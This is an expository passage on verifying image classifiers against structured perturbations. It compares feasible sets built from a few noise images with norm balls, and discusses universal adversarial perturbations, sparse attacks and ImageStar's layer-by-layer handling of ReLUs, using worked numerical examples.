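Here $*$ is convolution, and the noise image $x_0 * A$ is the blurred picture minus the sharp one. The feasible set is again a line segment. Brückner and Lomuscio construct box blur and sharpening in the same way. They compare their method with an earlier one, which lets each pixel vary independently between the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood. The earlier method covers many more kinds of blur but needs one coefficient per pixel.

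The single coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much of the blurred picture is mixed into the sharp one, not how far the camera moved. For a shake that averages five pixels along a diagonal, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the centre pixel a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each. A shorter shake would average three pixels with weights of one third, which no value of $\lambda$ produces. Covering shakes of several lengths requires a noise image for each length.

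Some combinations of disturbances are not linear in their coefficients. For example, if a blurred picture also passes through a multiplicative bias field, the formula contains the product of the two coefficients. A verifier can treat this product as a third coefficient with its own range, but the resulting set of images is larger than the true one. Rotations don't fit the model exactly either, because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle.

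Waves offer another way to describe gradual shading. A Fourier basis function is a pattern of regular stripes with a fixed direction and spacing. Two noise images are enough to let the stripes shift sideways, because

$$a\cos(\theta + \varphi) = (a\cos\varphi)\cos\theta - (a\sin\varphi)\sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ depends on the pixel's position, $a$ is the strength and $\varphi$ the shift. Allowing at most three full waves across the picture in each direction gives 49 patterns per colour channel, compared with 50,176 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224. Such stripes can also serve as an attack. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that networks are especially sensitive to stripes of certain frequencies, and that these account for at least some of the patterns that mislead a network on many different pictures.

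### Patterns computed from the network

An attacker who knows the network can use it to find the patterns that do the most damage. In the bell-pepper experiment, Tran and colleagues did this with DeepFool for each of 20 photographs. Each of the resulting sets contains only weakened versions of one known attack. A proof for such a set gives little assurance against other attacks, and every new photograph or network requires another search.

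A universal perturbation is one noise image that changes the network's label for most pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) start from $v = 0$ and go through a set of training pictures. If the network gives $x_i + v$ the same label as $x_i$, they use DeepFool to search for the smallest extra change that produces a different label, and add it to $v$. If $v$ then exceeds a size limit, they replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit. They repeat this until the fooling rate, the share of pictures whose label changes, is high enough.

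Each pattern was computed from 10,000 training pictures and could change each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness steps. When tested on 50,000 other photographs, the patterns changed the labels of 93.7% for the network VGG-F, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 77.8% for VGG-19. The VGG-19 pattern also changed the labels of at least 53% of the photographs on each of five other networks.

Khrulkov and Oseledets reach such patterns by linear algebra. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017), they start from the fact that a small change $v$ to a picture changes the values in a hidden layer by approximately $Jv$. The Jacobian matrix $J$ records how strongly each value in the layer reacts to each pixel. They stack the Jacobians of 64 pictures on top of one another and look for the pattern of fixed size that makes $Jv$ as large as possible:

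$$\text{maximise } \|Jv\|_q \quad \text{subject to } \|v\|_\infty = 1.$$

The solution is called a singular vector of $J$, in a generalised sense because the two sides use different norms. The stacked matrix would take up roughly 30 terabytes, so they never write it out and compute only its products with vectors. Starting from some pattern, they repeat the step

$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\big(J^{\top}\psi_q(Jv)\big), \qquad \psi_q(u) = \mathrm{sign}(u)\,|u|^{q-1},$$

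with $q = 10$ and both functions applied to each entry separately. The outer sign function makes every pixel of the pattern +1 or −1, and multiplying by 10 gives the same size limit as before. The solution is unique only up to its sign, so a coefficient range from −10 to 10 suits it well.

With the best layer for each network, Khrulkov and Oseledets report fooling rates of 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report higher rates, 77.8% for VGG-19 and 78.3% for VGG-16, but Khrulkov and Oseledets's method needs far fewer pictures and reached 56% on VGG-19 with 16. However, the approximation is only a rough guide to which labels will change. Of the four layers they list for VGG-19, the one with the largest reaction gave a fooling rate of 52%, while one with about a quarter of that reaction gave 60%.

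One universal pattern gives only one coefficient, but a larger family of noise images can be built from many perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many pictures, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's leading singular vectors are the directions that these perturbations have most in common. A random combination of the first 100, with an $\ell_2$ length of 2,000, changed the label of nearly 38% of new pictures on the network CaffeNet, compared with only 10% for a random pattern of the same length. If these 100 vectors are used as the noise images, each coefficient could range from −200 to 200. The longest combination would then have length $\sqrt{100 \times 200^2} = 2{,}000$, so no allowed perturbation would be longer than those tested.

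Later methods learn the shared noise images and the coefficients together. In *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021) learn a dictionary of noise images from many attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures. To attack a new picture, they keep the dictionary fixed and compute only the coefficients. In *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024) extend this method to ImageNet and find that the resulting perturbations transfer well between networks. In *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, Liu and Canu (2025) add a nonlinear projection after the weighted sum, so the possible perturbations may not form a zonotope even if the coefficients fill a box.

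Other recent methods search for the patterns differently. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the network's parameters and the training data during the search, so that the pattern does not depend too closely on one version of the network. *Compositional Targeted Multi Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) deals with networks that give a picture several labels at once. It computes one pattern per label, and an attacker can quickly combine these into a perturbation for any set of labels. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate patterns and keeps the better ones.

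### Patterns and ranges learned from photographs

All the ranges so far are the choice of an experimenter. Measuring them requires pairs of pictures that show the same scene with and without the disturbance. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use such pairs to train a neural network $g$ that turns an original picture and a short list of numbers $z$ into a perturbed picture. The learned perturbation set is

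$$S(x_0) = \{g(z, x_0) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The entries of $z$ act as the coefficients, although $z$ ranges over a ball instead of a box. If $g(z, x_0)$ were $x_0 + Vz$, this would be the noise-image model with a different bound on the coefficients. Since $g$ is nonlinear, the set of perturbed images can be curved, and moving $z$ twice as far need not double the change to the image. One learned set covers lighting changes and was learned from scenes photographed under several illuminations. Another covers common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images.

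A learned set may miss the disturbance it is meant to describe, so Wong and Kolter measure how far a real perturbed picture is from the closest member of the set and from a typical member. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, these errors were 0.005 and 0.029, and for lighting they were 0.006 and 0.049. They also prove that both errors are bounded if training succeeds well enough. These results do not make the set a complete description of real lighting, but anyone with new pairs of photographs can run the same tests to check how good the description is.

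The first test also works for fixed noise images, and is easier to apply to them. Suppose a camera records the two-by-two scene as (131, 84, 69, 104) instead of (120, 80, 60, 100), a change of (11, 4, 9, 4). The best-fitting coefficients for the two lighting patterns are 7 and 3, which account for a change of (10, 4, 10, 4) and leave an error of one step in each left pixel. Repeating the fit for many pairs shows which coefficients occur in practice and how much of the change the patterns leave unexplained. Large errors mean the list is missing a pattern, and widening the coefficient ranges will not fix that.

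### An attacker who uses other patterns

An attacker can use patterns that aren't on the list, so a short list may offer little protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images to which they had added one of ten universal perturbations, each scaled by the smallest coefficient that changed the label. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7%. After another round of retraining with ten new patterns, the figure was 80.0%. The experiment involved training, not verification, but a proof for the ten patterns would not have covered the new one either, unless it was a weighted sum of them with coefficients within the ranges.

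That would be unlikely, because there are many universal perturbations. Five computed for the same network from different orderings of the training pictures were almost at right angles to one another, so no weighted sum of four of them comes close to the fifth.

A short list of noise images is even less adequate for robustly trained networks. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) examined attacks on individual MNIST pictures. Most attacks on an ordinary network lay close to the span of a few singular vectors, but this was not true for networks trained to resist attacks. Similarly, Liu and Canu found that the space of attacks they learned on an ordinary network was contained in the one they learned on a robust network.

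A fixed list of noise images is much easier to justify when nobody chooses the disturbance to exploit the network's weak points. This is true of fog, scanner faults and camera shake, and engineers can compare the list with recorded pictures. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, asks whether an adversarial example is representative of the risk from random perturbations of the same size or is an untypical worst case. The analysis uses random perturbations whose bias toward the adversarial direction can be adjusted from none to almost complete. For a physical disturbance, the strength of that bias is an empirical question, and the worst pattern of a given size may never occur.

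Some deliberate attacks have limits too. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, point out that many attackers cannot compute a new perturbation for each picture in real time and must use the same one throughout. They consider it overly conservative to assume otherwise. But their attacker may still choose any pattern within a norm ball before the attack begins, so this argument supports a fixed list of noise images only if the attacker's equipment restricts that choice or the defender already knows the pattern.

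A defender can also make the list less rigid by adding one noise image per pixel, each with a narrow coefficient range such as −1 to 1. In the two-by-two example, this would add the recorded picture (131, 84, 69, 104) to the feasible set. The enlarged set contains a small $\ell_\infty$ ball around each original feasible image, meaning every image that differs from it by at most one step per pixel. This requires $n$ additional coefficients.

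## Comparison with norm-ball perturbations

An $\ell_\infty$ ball is a feasible set with one noise image for each of the $n$ pixel values. Each noise image is 1 at that value's position and 0 everywhere else, and every coefficient ranges from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Software that verifies networks over noise images can therefore also handle $\ell_\infty$ balls, but with $n$ coefficients instead of a few.

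Some other norm balls are not zonotopes. An $\ell_2$ ball is round, while a zonotope built from finitely many noise images has flat faces. The $\ell_1$ ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to $\epsilon$, also has flat faces, but with three pixel values it is an octahedron, and its triangular faces lack the central symmetry that every face of a zonotope has. A star set can still describe the $\ell_1$ ball exactly by giving each pixel value two noise images, one that raises it and one that lowers it, and requiring all coefficients to be at least 0 and to add up to at most $\epsilon$.

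### The smallest ball around a feasible set

Suppose that every coefficient range is symmetric, so that $\lambda_i$ lies between $-\rho_i$ and $\rho_i$. The $j$-th pixel value can then change by up to $\sum_i \rho_i |v_{i,j}|$, and some feasible image reaches this limit. An $\ell_\infty$ ball around $x_0$ contains the feasible set only if its radius is at least as large as every one of these sums. The smallest such radius is

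$$\epsilon^* = \max_j \sum_i \rho_i\,|v_{i,j}|.$$

In the two-by-two example, one coefficient changes the overall brightness by up to 10 steps, and the other shifts the two columns in opposite directions by up to 5. These limits add up to 15 for every pixel, so $\epsilon^* = 15$.

If the ranges are not symmetric, the ball around $x_0$ must reach the farther of each pixel's two limits, so a ball around the centre of the feasible set can be smaller. For the camera that always overexposes by 5 to 10 steps, the ball around $x_0$ still needs a radius of 15, while the ball around the centre needs 7.5.

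One strongly affected pixel is enough to make the enclosing ball useless. The darkening attack of Tran and colleagues on MNIST leaves most pixels unchanged but can turn a white one black, so the smallest $\ell_\infty$ ball around the original that contains all the darkened pictures has a radius of 255 and therefore contains every greyscale picture of the same size.

The feasible set usually contains no ball of any size. If the noise images do not span the image space, which is always the case when there are fewer than $n$ of them, some nonzero vector $a$ is orthogonal to all of them. The weighted sum $a \cdot x$ then has the same value at every feasible image, so moving any distance from a feasible image in the direction of $a$ leaves the set. In the example, the two left pixels always differ by 60, so brightening the first pixel alone by a hundredth of a step leaves the set.

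If the noise images do span the space and every range has some width, the set contains a ball around its centre. A radius $\eta$ is small enough exactly when

$$\eta\,\|a\|_1 \le \sum_i \rho_i\,|a \cdot v_i| \quad \text{for every } a,$$

where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $a$. The left side is the most that $a \cdot x$ can rise above its central value within the ball, and the right side is the most it can rise within the feasible set.

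### Which guarantees carry over

A proof that the network's label stays the same throughout the enclosing ball also covers the feasible set, which lies inside the ball. If the proof covers only images with pixel values between 0 and 255, it covers only the feasible images in that range. A misclassified feasible image is also a counterexample for the ball, but a misclassified image elsewhere in the ball does not show whether any feasible image is misclassified.

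A proof for the feasible set gives no guarantee for the ball. Suppose that the score margin in the two-by-two example is

$$M(x) = 5 - |x_1 - x_3 - 60|,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_3$ are the left pixels. The margin is 5 at every feasible image, and would remain 5 if we made the coefficient ranges a hundred times as wide. But raising the first pixel by 3 steps and lowering the third by 3 brings the margin down to −1. Multiplying the absolute value by 1,000 would put failures within 0.003 steps of the original without affecting a single feasible image.

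### The worst case for a linear score

For a linear score we can calculate how much the two kinds of set differ. Let $M(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel value. This is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so the range formula for weighted sums gives its lowest value over the feasible set. With symmetric ranges, the lowest margin is

$$M(x_0) - \sum_i \rho_i\,|w \cdot v_i|.$$

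For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, each noise image changes only one pixel value, so $w \cdot v_j = w_j$ and the margin falls by $\epsilon\,\|w\|_1$. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) point out in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* that the fast gradient sign method, an early attack, exploits this. The method moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. Each pixel value contributes, so the total effect grows with the size of the picture.

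The fall over the feasible set can never exceed the fall over the enclosing ball:

$$\sum_i \rho_i\,|w \cdot v_i| \ \le\ \sum_j |w_j| \sum_i \rho_i\,|v_{i,j}| \ \le\ \epsilon^*\,\|w\|_1.$$

The first inequality is strict when a noise image's changes to different pixels partly cancel in their effect on the score. The second is strict when some of the pixels that affect the score cannot change by as much as $\epsilon^*$.

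In the two-by-two example, let $w = (2, -1, 1, -2)$ and $b = 20$, which gives the original image a margin of 40. Overall brightness does not affect this score, because $w \cdot v_1 = 2 - 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, but the column pattern affects it strongly, with $w \cdot v_2 = 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6$. The weights have an $\ell_1$ norm of 6 and an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{10}$. The farthest feasible images are at an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$ from the original.

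| Permitted set | Largest fall in the margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | $10 \cdot 0 + 5 \cdot 6 = 30$ | 10 |
| Enclosing $\ell_2$ ball, radius 22.4 | $\sqrt{500} \cdot \sqrt{10} \approx 70.7$ | −30.7 |
| Enclosing $\ell_\infty$ ball, radius 15 | $15 \cdot 6 = 90$ | −50 |

The label is certain throughout the feasible set, but not throughout either ball. The worst image in the $\ell_\infty$ ball is (105, 95, 45, 115), which results from applying the column pattern with a coefficient of −15, three times the permitted strength. The ball contains this image because it lets each pixel change by up to 15 steps. Ten of those steps are meant for overall brightness, but an attacker can use them on the column pattern instead.

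The largest $\ell_\infty$ ball on which this classifier keeps its label has a radius of $40/6 \approx 6.7$. It contains the feasible images with $|\lambda_1| + |\lambda_2| \le 6.7$, which make up only five twelfths of the coefficient box. A norm-ball guarantee would not cover the rest, although the classifier labels all of it correctly.

### Noise images drawn at random

In a large picture, a short list of noise images leaves out almost all directions, and the effect depends heavily on how the list came about. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied lists drawn at random. They compared the shortest perturbation that changes the label, $\delta$, with the shortest one that is a weighted sum of $r$ random noise images, $\delta_r$. For linear classifiers they proved that, with high probability,

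$$\|\delta_r\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{r}}\;\|\delta\|_2.$$

With two classes, the shortest unrestricted path from $x_0$ to the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, runs along $w$ and has length $M(x_0)/\|w\|_2$. If the perturbation must be a weighted sum of the noise images, only the projection of $w$ onto their span helps, and this projection replaces $w$ in the formula. Projecting onto a random $r$-dimensional subspace preserves, on average, a fraction $r/n$ of the squared length of $w$.

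For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a single random noise image has to be about 388 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label. If the perturbation can be any weighted sum of random noise images, with one image for every hundred dimensions of the photograph, the factor drops to about 10. Fawzi and colleagues emphasise the second figure because a perturbation ten times as long as an invisible one may still be invisible.

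The norm-ball result limits the length of the perturbation, whereas the noise-image model limits each coefficient separately. This makes little difference for a linear score. If the random noise images are orthogonal and equal in length, and their coefficients have equal symmetric ranges, the largest drop in the score over the coefficient box averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 80%, of the largest drop over the smallest $\ell_2$ ball containing the box in the same subspace.

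A neural network's boundary is curved, so the result holds only under a condition on the curvature. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary between two classes. Each ball touches the boundary at one point and stays on one side of it, and the tightest point determines a radius $R$. Their theorem requires $R$ to be at least $5n/r$ times the distance from the picture to the boundary. This is at least 500 times the distance when $r$ is a hundredth of $n$, and more than 750,000 times for a single noise image on the colour photograph. Under this condition, the ratio stays between 0.875 and 1.45 times $\sqrt{n/r}$, apart from factors that approach 1 as $r$ grows. The condition doesn't apply to boundaries between classes that are too far away to matter.

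Fawzi and colleagues did not measure $R$, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices, and the boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met. They also tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 pictures for each and subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the dimensions. On average, the measured ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times $\sqrt{n/r}$. This is good evidence for random subspaces of that size, but it doesn't cover lists of only two or ten noise images.

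The restriction weakens the attack more in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Godfrey and colleagues let an attack change only a random selection of $r$ pixel values, each by at most $\epsilon$. Such an attack can lower a linear score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the selected weights' absolute values, which averages $(r/n)\,\epsilon\,\|w\|_1$. To match an unrestricted attack, it needs a radius $n/r$ times as large, without the square root. Their results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet followed this rule closely. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the curves of attack success for different $r$ nearly coincided when plotted against $\epsilon r/n$.

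### Noise images chosen to do damage

All of this depends on drawing the noise images without regard to the network. For a linear classifier, an attacker who sets $v_1 = w$ needs only one noise image to reach the boundary by the shortest route, and the factor of 388 becomes 1. A noise image at right angles to $w$ has no effect on the classifier's output at any strength, like the overall brightness in the two-by-two example.

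Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, extend this to nonlinear classifiers with two classes. In place of $w$, they use the gradient of the score at a picture, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. They scale the gradient to length 1 and measure the length of its projection onto the span of the noise images. For random noise images, this length is about $\sqrt{r/n}$, in agreement with Fawzi and colleagues. It can be far larger if the noise images are the leading directions shared by the gradients at many pictures. If the boundary is smooth enough, a larger projection guarantees that a perturbation of a given length changes the labels of more pictures, so the number of noise images alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a list is.

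Real networks have such common directions. At an $\ell_2$ length of 2,000, the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed CaffeNet's labels for 85% of the pictures, while random noise of the same length changed 10%. They estimate that random noise would have to be about ten times as long to change most labels. They argue that even the best universal perturbation would have to be about that long if the boundaries near different pictures had unrelated orientations.

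The curvature of the decision boundary also matters. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) identifies a small subspace of directions in which the boundary curves in the same way near many pictures. It reports that, for the small network LeNet on CIFAR-10, random perturbations from this subspace changed nearly 85% of the labels at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needed.

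The most detailed measurements come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on, up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next and usually stayed short for random mixtures of these directions. The boundary also curved more within these subspaces than within random ones, so the nearly flat slices that Fawzi and colleagues found along random directions are a poor guide to the boundary's shape along chosen ones. The distances for mixtures are somewhat biased in the attacker's favor, because Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points with invalid pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary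 network.

Patterns from physical causes are neither random nor chosen to do damage. Fawzi and colleagues tested one such list, made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random sizes and positions, with one word image for every 228 dimensions. A weighted sum of these images, too faint to see, made a network label the picture "pineapple", roughly as expected from the theory for random subspaces. Smooth shading or stripes may behave differently, so $\sqrt{n/r}$ is at best a first guess for physical patterns. Computing the projection of the gradient gives a better estimate.

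### Attacks on a few unknown pixels

The noise-image model fixes the patterns before the attack. A sparse attack, or $\ell_0$ attack, fixes only the number of pixels $t$, and the attacker may choose any $t$ pixels and give them any valid values. For each choice of pixels, the permitted pictures form an ordinary feasible set with one noise image per chosen pixel value. The $\ell_0$ ball is the union of these sets over all choices of $t$ pixels. For five pixels in a 28 by 28 picture, the union contains about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets.

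This union isn't convex. With $t = 1$, an attacker may brighten either the first pixel or the second by 100 steps, but the average of the two resulting pictures has two changed pixels, which exceeds the limit of one. Zonotopes and star sets are convex, so neither can represent the union exactly. The smallest box around the union is no help either, because any pixel might be changed and the box therefore contains every picture.

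Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, found the convex hull of the union, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. For a greyscale picture, the hull consists of the valid pictures in which the pixels' changes add up to at most $t$, with each change measured as a fraction of the way from the pixel's original value to black or to white. The hull is a star set with two noise images per pixel, one towards white and one towards black.

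The lowest value of a linear score is the same over the union as over its hull: the original score minus the sum of the $t$ largest amounts by which single pixels can lower it. In the two-by-two example, the four pixels can lower the score by 240, 175, 60 and 310. With $t = 2$, the largest possible fall is $310 + 240 = 550$, compared with 785 for the box. If we drop the condition that pixel values stay valid and keep only the limit on the sum of the fractions, the bound is $2 \cdot 310 = 620$. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that this looser set has nearly the same volume as the hull in large pictures, so volume is a poor guide to how useful a set is for verification. Their exact bound made CoVerD, an existing $\ell_0$ verifier, between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems.

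In the example, the classifier with margin 40 withstands every combination of the two lighting patterns, but a sparse attack can make the margin negative by brightening the fourth pixel alone by more than 20 steps.

A verifier can avoid checking trillions of pixel choices separately, because a proof for a larger group of pixels covers all the smaller groups inside it. For example, one proof that allows any changes to 30 particular pixels covers 142,506 choices of five. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem more flexibly. Each subproblem specifies a group of pixels and limits how many changes may fall outside it. If the bounds are too loose to settle a subproblem, the verifier splits it further, in the worst case down to five fixed pixels, which an exact solver then checks. With up to five changed pixels, the tool verified 87.2% of the test cases on fully connected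 networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The best earlier tool, which includes the bound of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, verified 42.5% and 61.4%. The networks classified small images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A certificate for an $\ell_0$ ball is much harder to prove than one for a fixed selection, but it covers the darkening of any $t$ pixels. The MNIST darkening attack changes about 15 pixels on average, so an $\ell_0$ certificate would need a budget three times as large as the one in these results to cover it.

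### The case for norm balls

Specifying a norm ball takes one number, its radius, rather than a list of noise patterns. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, observe that researchers really care about natural or imperceptible changes, but use simpler sets partly because they have to specify the set explicitly. A norm ball also covers patterns within its radius that nobody has thought of, while the noise-image model protects only against patterns the defender already knows.

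But choosing a ball also requires a judgement about which changes are possible, which is easy to overlook when the ball is specified by a single number. Montasser and colleagues ask whether a learner could instead use an attack procedure that returns a misclassified perturbation whenever one exists, without being given an explicit set. They prove that this works for certain classes of predictors, but acknowledge that whoever programs such a perfect attack must still build the set into it, and that running it is generally intractable.

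A more practical advantage of norm balls is that they have shared benchmarks. *Beyond ℓp*, an online guide to neural network verification, notes that most benchmarks use norm balls, including those of the annual verification competition, so researchers can reuse one another's results. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes the $\ell_\infty$ accuracies of several ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench and relates them to a geometric property of the same networks. Two groups that verify networks against different lists of noise images cannot compare their results in this way. To do so, they would have to agree on a list and publish it with its ranges as a common test, as Pal and colleagues do for segmentation.

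Radii are also easy to compare, because balls around the same picture are nested. A proof for radius 8/255 implies one for 4/255. Two feasible sets usually overlap without either containing the other, so a proof for one doesn't imply a proof for the other. Comparing their enclosing radii $\epsilon^*$ doesn't solve this, because $\epsilon^*$ is 15 both for a set on which the example classifier is safe and for a ball on which it fails. Equal radii also allow different amounts of change in pictures of different sizes. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of four brightness steps allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to 112 on an MNIST digit and up to 1,552 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

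### The case against norm balls

Many changes that leave the content of a picture intact are large in every norm. Making the two-by-two picture lighter by 30 steps preserves all the differences between its pixels. An $\ell_\infty$ ball that includes the lighter picture has a radius of at least 30, so it also includes (90, 90, 90, 90), a blank grey square. No classifier should have to give the blank square the original label. Shrinking the ball enough to exclude the blank square also excludes the lighter picture. A ball with a radius of half the brightness scale contains the uniform mid-grey picture whatever the original picture, so no classifier can be robust at that radius for two pictures with different labels.

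One can defend small norm balls as a test of whether the classifier is stable under changes too small to matter, with large known disturbances, such as changes in lighting, left to a separate test. This defense is fair as long as nobody presents the radius as a measure of general robustness. *Beyond ℓp* warns that standard verification can protect against threats that never occur and miss real ones.

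Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from MNIST test digits to the nearest training digit, and found that adversarial examples lie much closer. In one case, the network mislabelled a picture only 0.2 from a training digit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any ball that a verifier can certify around a training digit must exclude such pictures, so it cannot reach the test digits. By their count, certified balls around the training digits covered 0% of the test digits. They propose to certify regions defined by which of the network's neurons are active for most pictures of a class, and such a region covered up to 84% of the test digits.

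That comparison holds norm balls to a standard that local robustness is not meant to meet. A certificate for one picture covers disturbances of that picture, not other people's handwriting. Noise images around the training digits would not cover other people's handwriting any better unless they described differences in handwriting. A drawback of the regions that Geng and colleagues certify is that they depend on the network, and a person cannot tell from a picture alone whether it belongs to one.

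A classifier may fail inside a norm ball only on images that no camera would produce, such as speckles that line up with the network's weights. A verifier that checks the whole ball then rejects the classifier even though it would work in practice, as in the two-by-two example. But if an attacker can change pixel values directly, the verifier should include the speckles, because the attacker would use them.

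A defender can also combine the two kinds of set, by adding to the list one noise image per pixel value with a range from $-\eta$ to $\eta$. For a linear score with symmetric ranges, the two falls simply add up:

$$\sum_i \rho_i\,|w \cdot v_i| + \eta\,\|w\|_1.$$

In the two-by-two example this is $30 + 6\eta$, so the classifier keeps its label under every permitted lighting change combined with any noise of up to 1.6 brightness steps per pixel.

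## Passing the feasible set through a network layer by layer

If the score margin is a linear function of the pixels, a single sum gives its minimum over the feasible set. A neural network alternates linear and nonlinear layers, and only the nonlinear ones are hard to handle. The ImageStar method of Tran and colleagues passes the centre image, the noise images and the constraints on the coefficients through both kinds of layer to the class scores.

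### Linear layers

If we write the weights of a convolutional layer as one large matrix $W$ and the constants it adds, called biases, as a vector $b$, the layer turns a feasible image into

$$W\Big(x_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i v_i\Big) + b = (Wx_0 + b) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(Wv_i).$$

The verifier runs the layer once on the centre image, with the bias, and once on each noise image, without the bias. Adding the bias to the noise images would wrongly multiply it by the coefficients. The coefficients and their constraints do not change. The new set contains exactly the outputs the layer can produce.

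One filter in the paper by Tran and colleagues has weights 1, 1, −1 and 0, read row by row, and a bias of −1. For the two-by-two picture (120, 80, 60, 100), the filter gives $120 + 80 - 60 - 1 = 139$. The weights alone give $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ for the overall brightness pattern $v_1$ and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ for the column pattern $v_2$. The output is therefore $139 + \lambda_1 - \lambda_2$, which ranges from 124 to 154 over the coefficient box.

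Average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its mean, is linear too. The column pattern averages to zero, so the mean of the four pixels is $90 + \lambda_1$ and the pattern has no effect on any later layer. Fully connected layers work the same way, and so does batch normalisation, which in a trained network rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. With $r$ noise images, each of these layers must be run $r + 1$ times.

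### Splitting the set at a ReLU

A ReLU layer acts separately on each neuron, or hidden value, that the previous layer computed. If a neuron is positive for every permitted coefficient vector, the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If it is negative for every permitted vector, the verifier sets that position to zero in the centre image and in all the noise images. A neuron whose sign depends on the coefficients is harder to handle.

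Tran and colleagues give the example of a neuron with the value $-1 + \alpha$, where the coefficient $\alpha$ lies between −2 and 2. The neuron ranges from −3 to 1 and changes sign at $\alpha = 1$. Their exact method cuts the set in two at this point:

- for $1 \le \alpha \le 2$, the output is $-1 + \alpha$;
- for $-2 \le \alpha \le 1$, the output is 0.

(The paper prints the condition $\alpha \le 1$ for both parts.) Each part is again an ImageStar, with one more inequality in its predicate, and the method takes both to the next neuron. In the worst case, $N$ neurons produce $2^N$ sets.

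When there are only a few noise images, the first ReLU layer, with $N$ neurons, divides the feasible set into far fewer than $2^N$ pieces. With one coefficient, the feasible set is a line segment, and each neuron changes sign at most once along it, so there are at most $N + 1$ pieces. With two coefficients, each neuron cuts the coefficient box along a straight line, which gives at most $1 + N + N(N-1)/2$ pieces. For 100 neurons, these limits are 101 and 5,051, compared with $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Later layers can cut every piece again, so the total still grows with the depth of the network.

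The exact method finds failures that checking only the corners of the feasible set can miss. For example, the margin $M = \big|\,|\lambda_1| - 5\,\big| - 1$ is 4 at the original image and at every corner, but negative at some points in between. A ReLU network that computes this margin switches linear formulas at $\lambda_1 = -5$, 0 and 5, so the method produces four pieces. The margin is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at an end, and checking the ends finds the minimum of −1 at $\lambda_1 = \pm 5$. The pieces are still described by the original coefficients, so the verifier can also compute exactly which images fail, namely those with $4 < |\lambda_1| < 6$. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the tool NNV can construct and display the complete set of counterexamples.

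### Replacing the split with a triangle

To avoid the growing number of sets, Tran and colleagues also offer an approximate method that keeps a single set. It gives the output of the uncertain neuron its own new coefficient $\beta$ and ties it to $\alpha$ by three inequalities:

$$\beta \ge 0, \qquad \beta \ge -1 + \alpha, \qquad \beta \le 0.5 + 0.25\,\alpha.$$

The first two hold because a ReLU never returns less than zero or less than its input. The third keeps the output on or below the straight line between the two ends of the true graph, which runs from 0 at $\alpha = -2$ to 1 at $\alpha = 2$. For a neuron $z$ with a range from $l$ to $u$, this line is $u(z - l)/(u - l)$. In the plane of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the true graph. The error is largest at $\alpha = 1$, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows anything up to 0.75.

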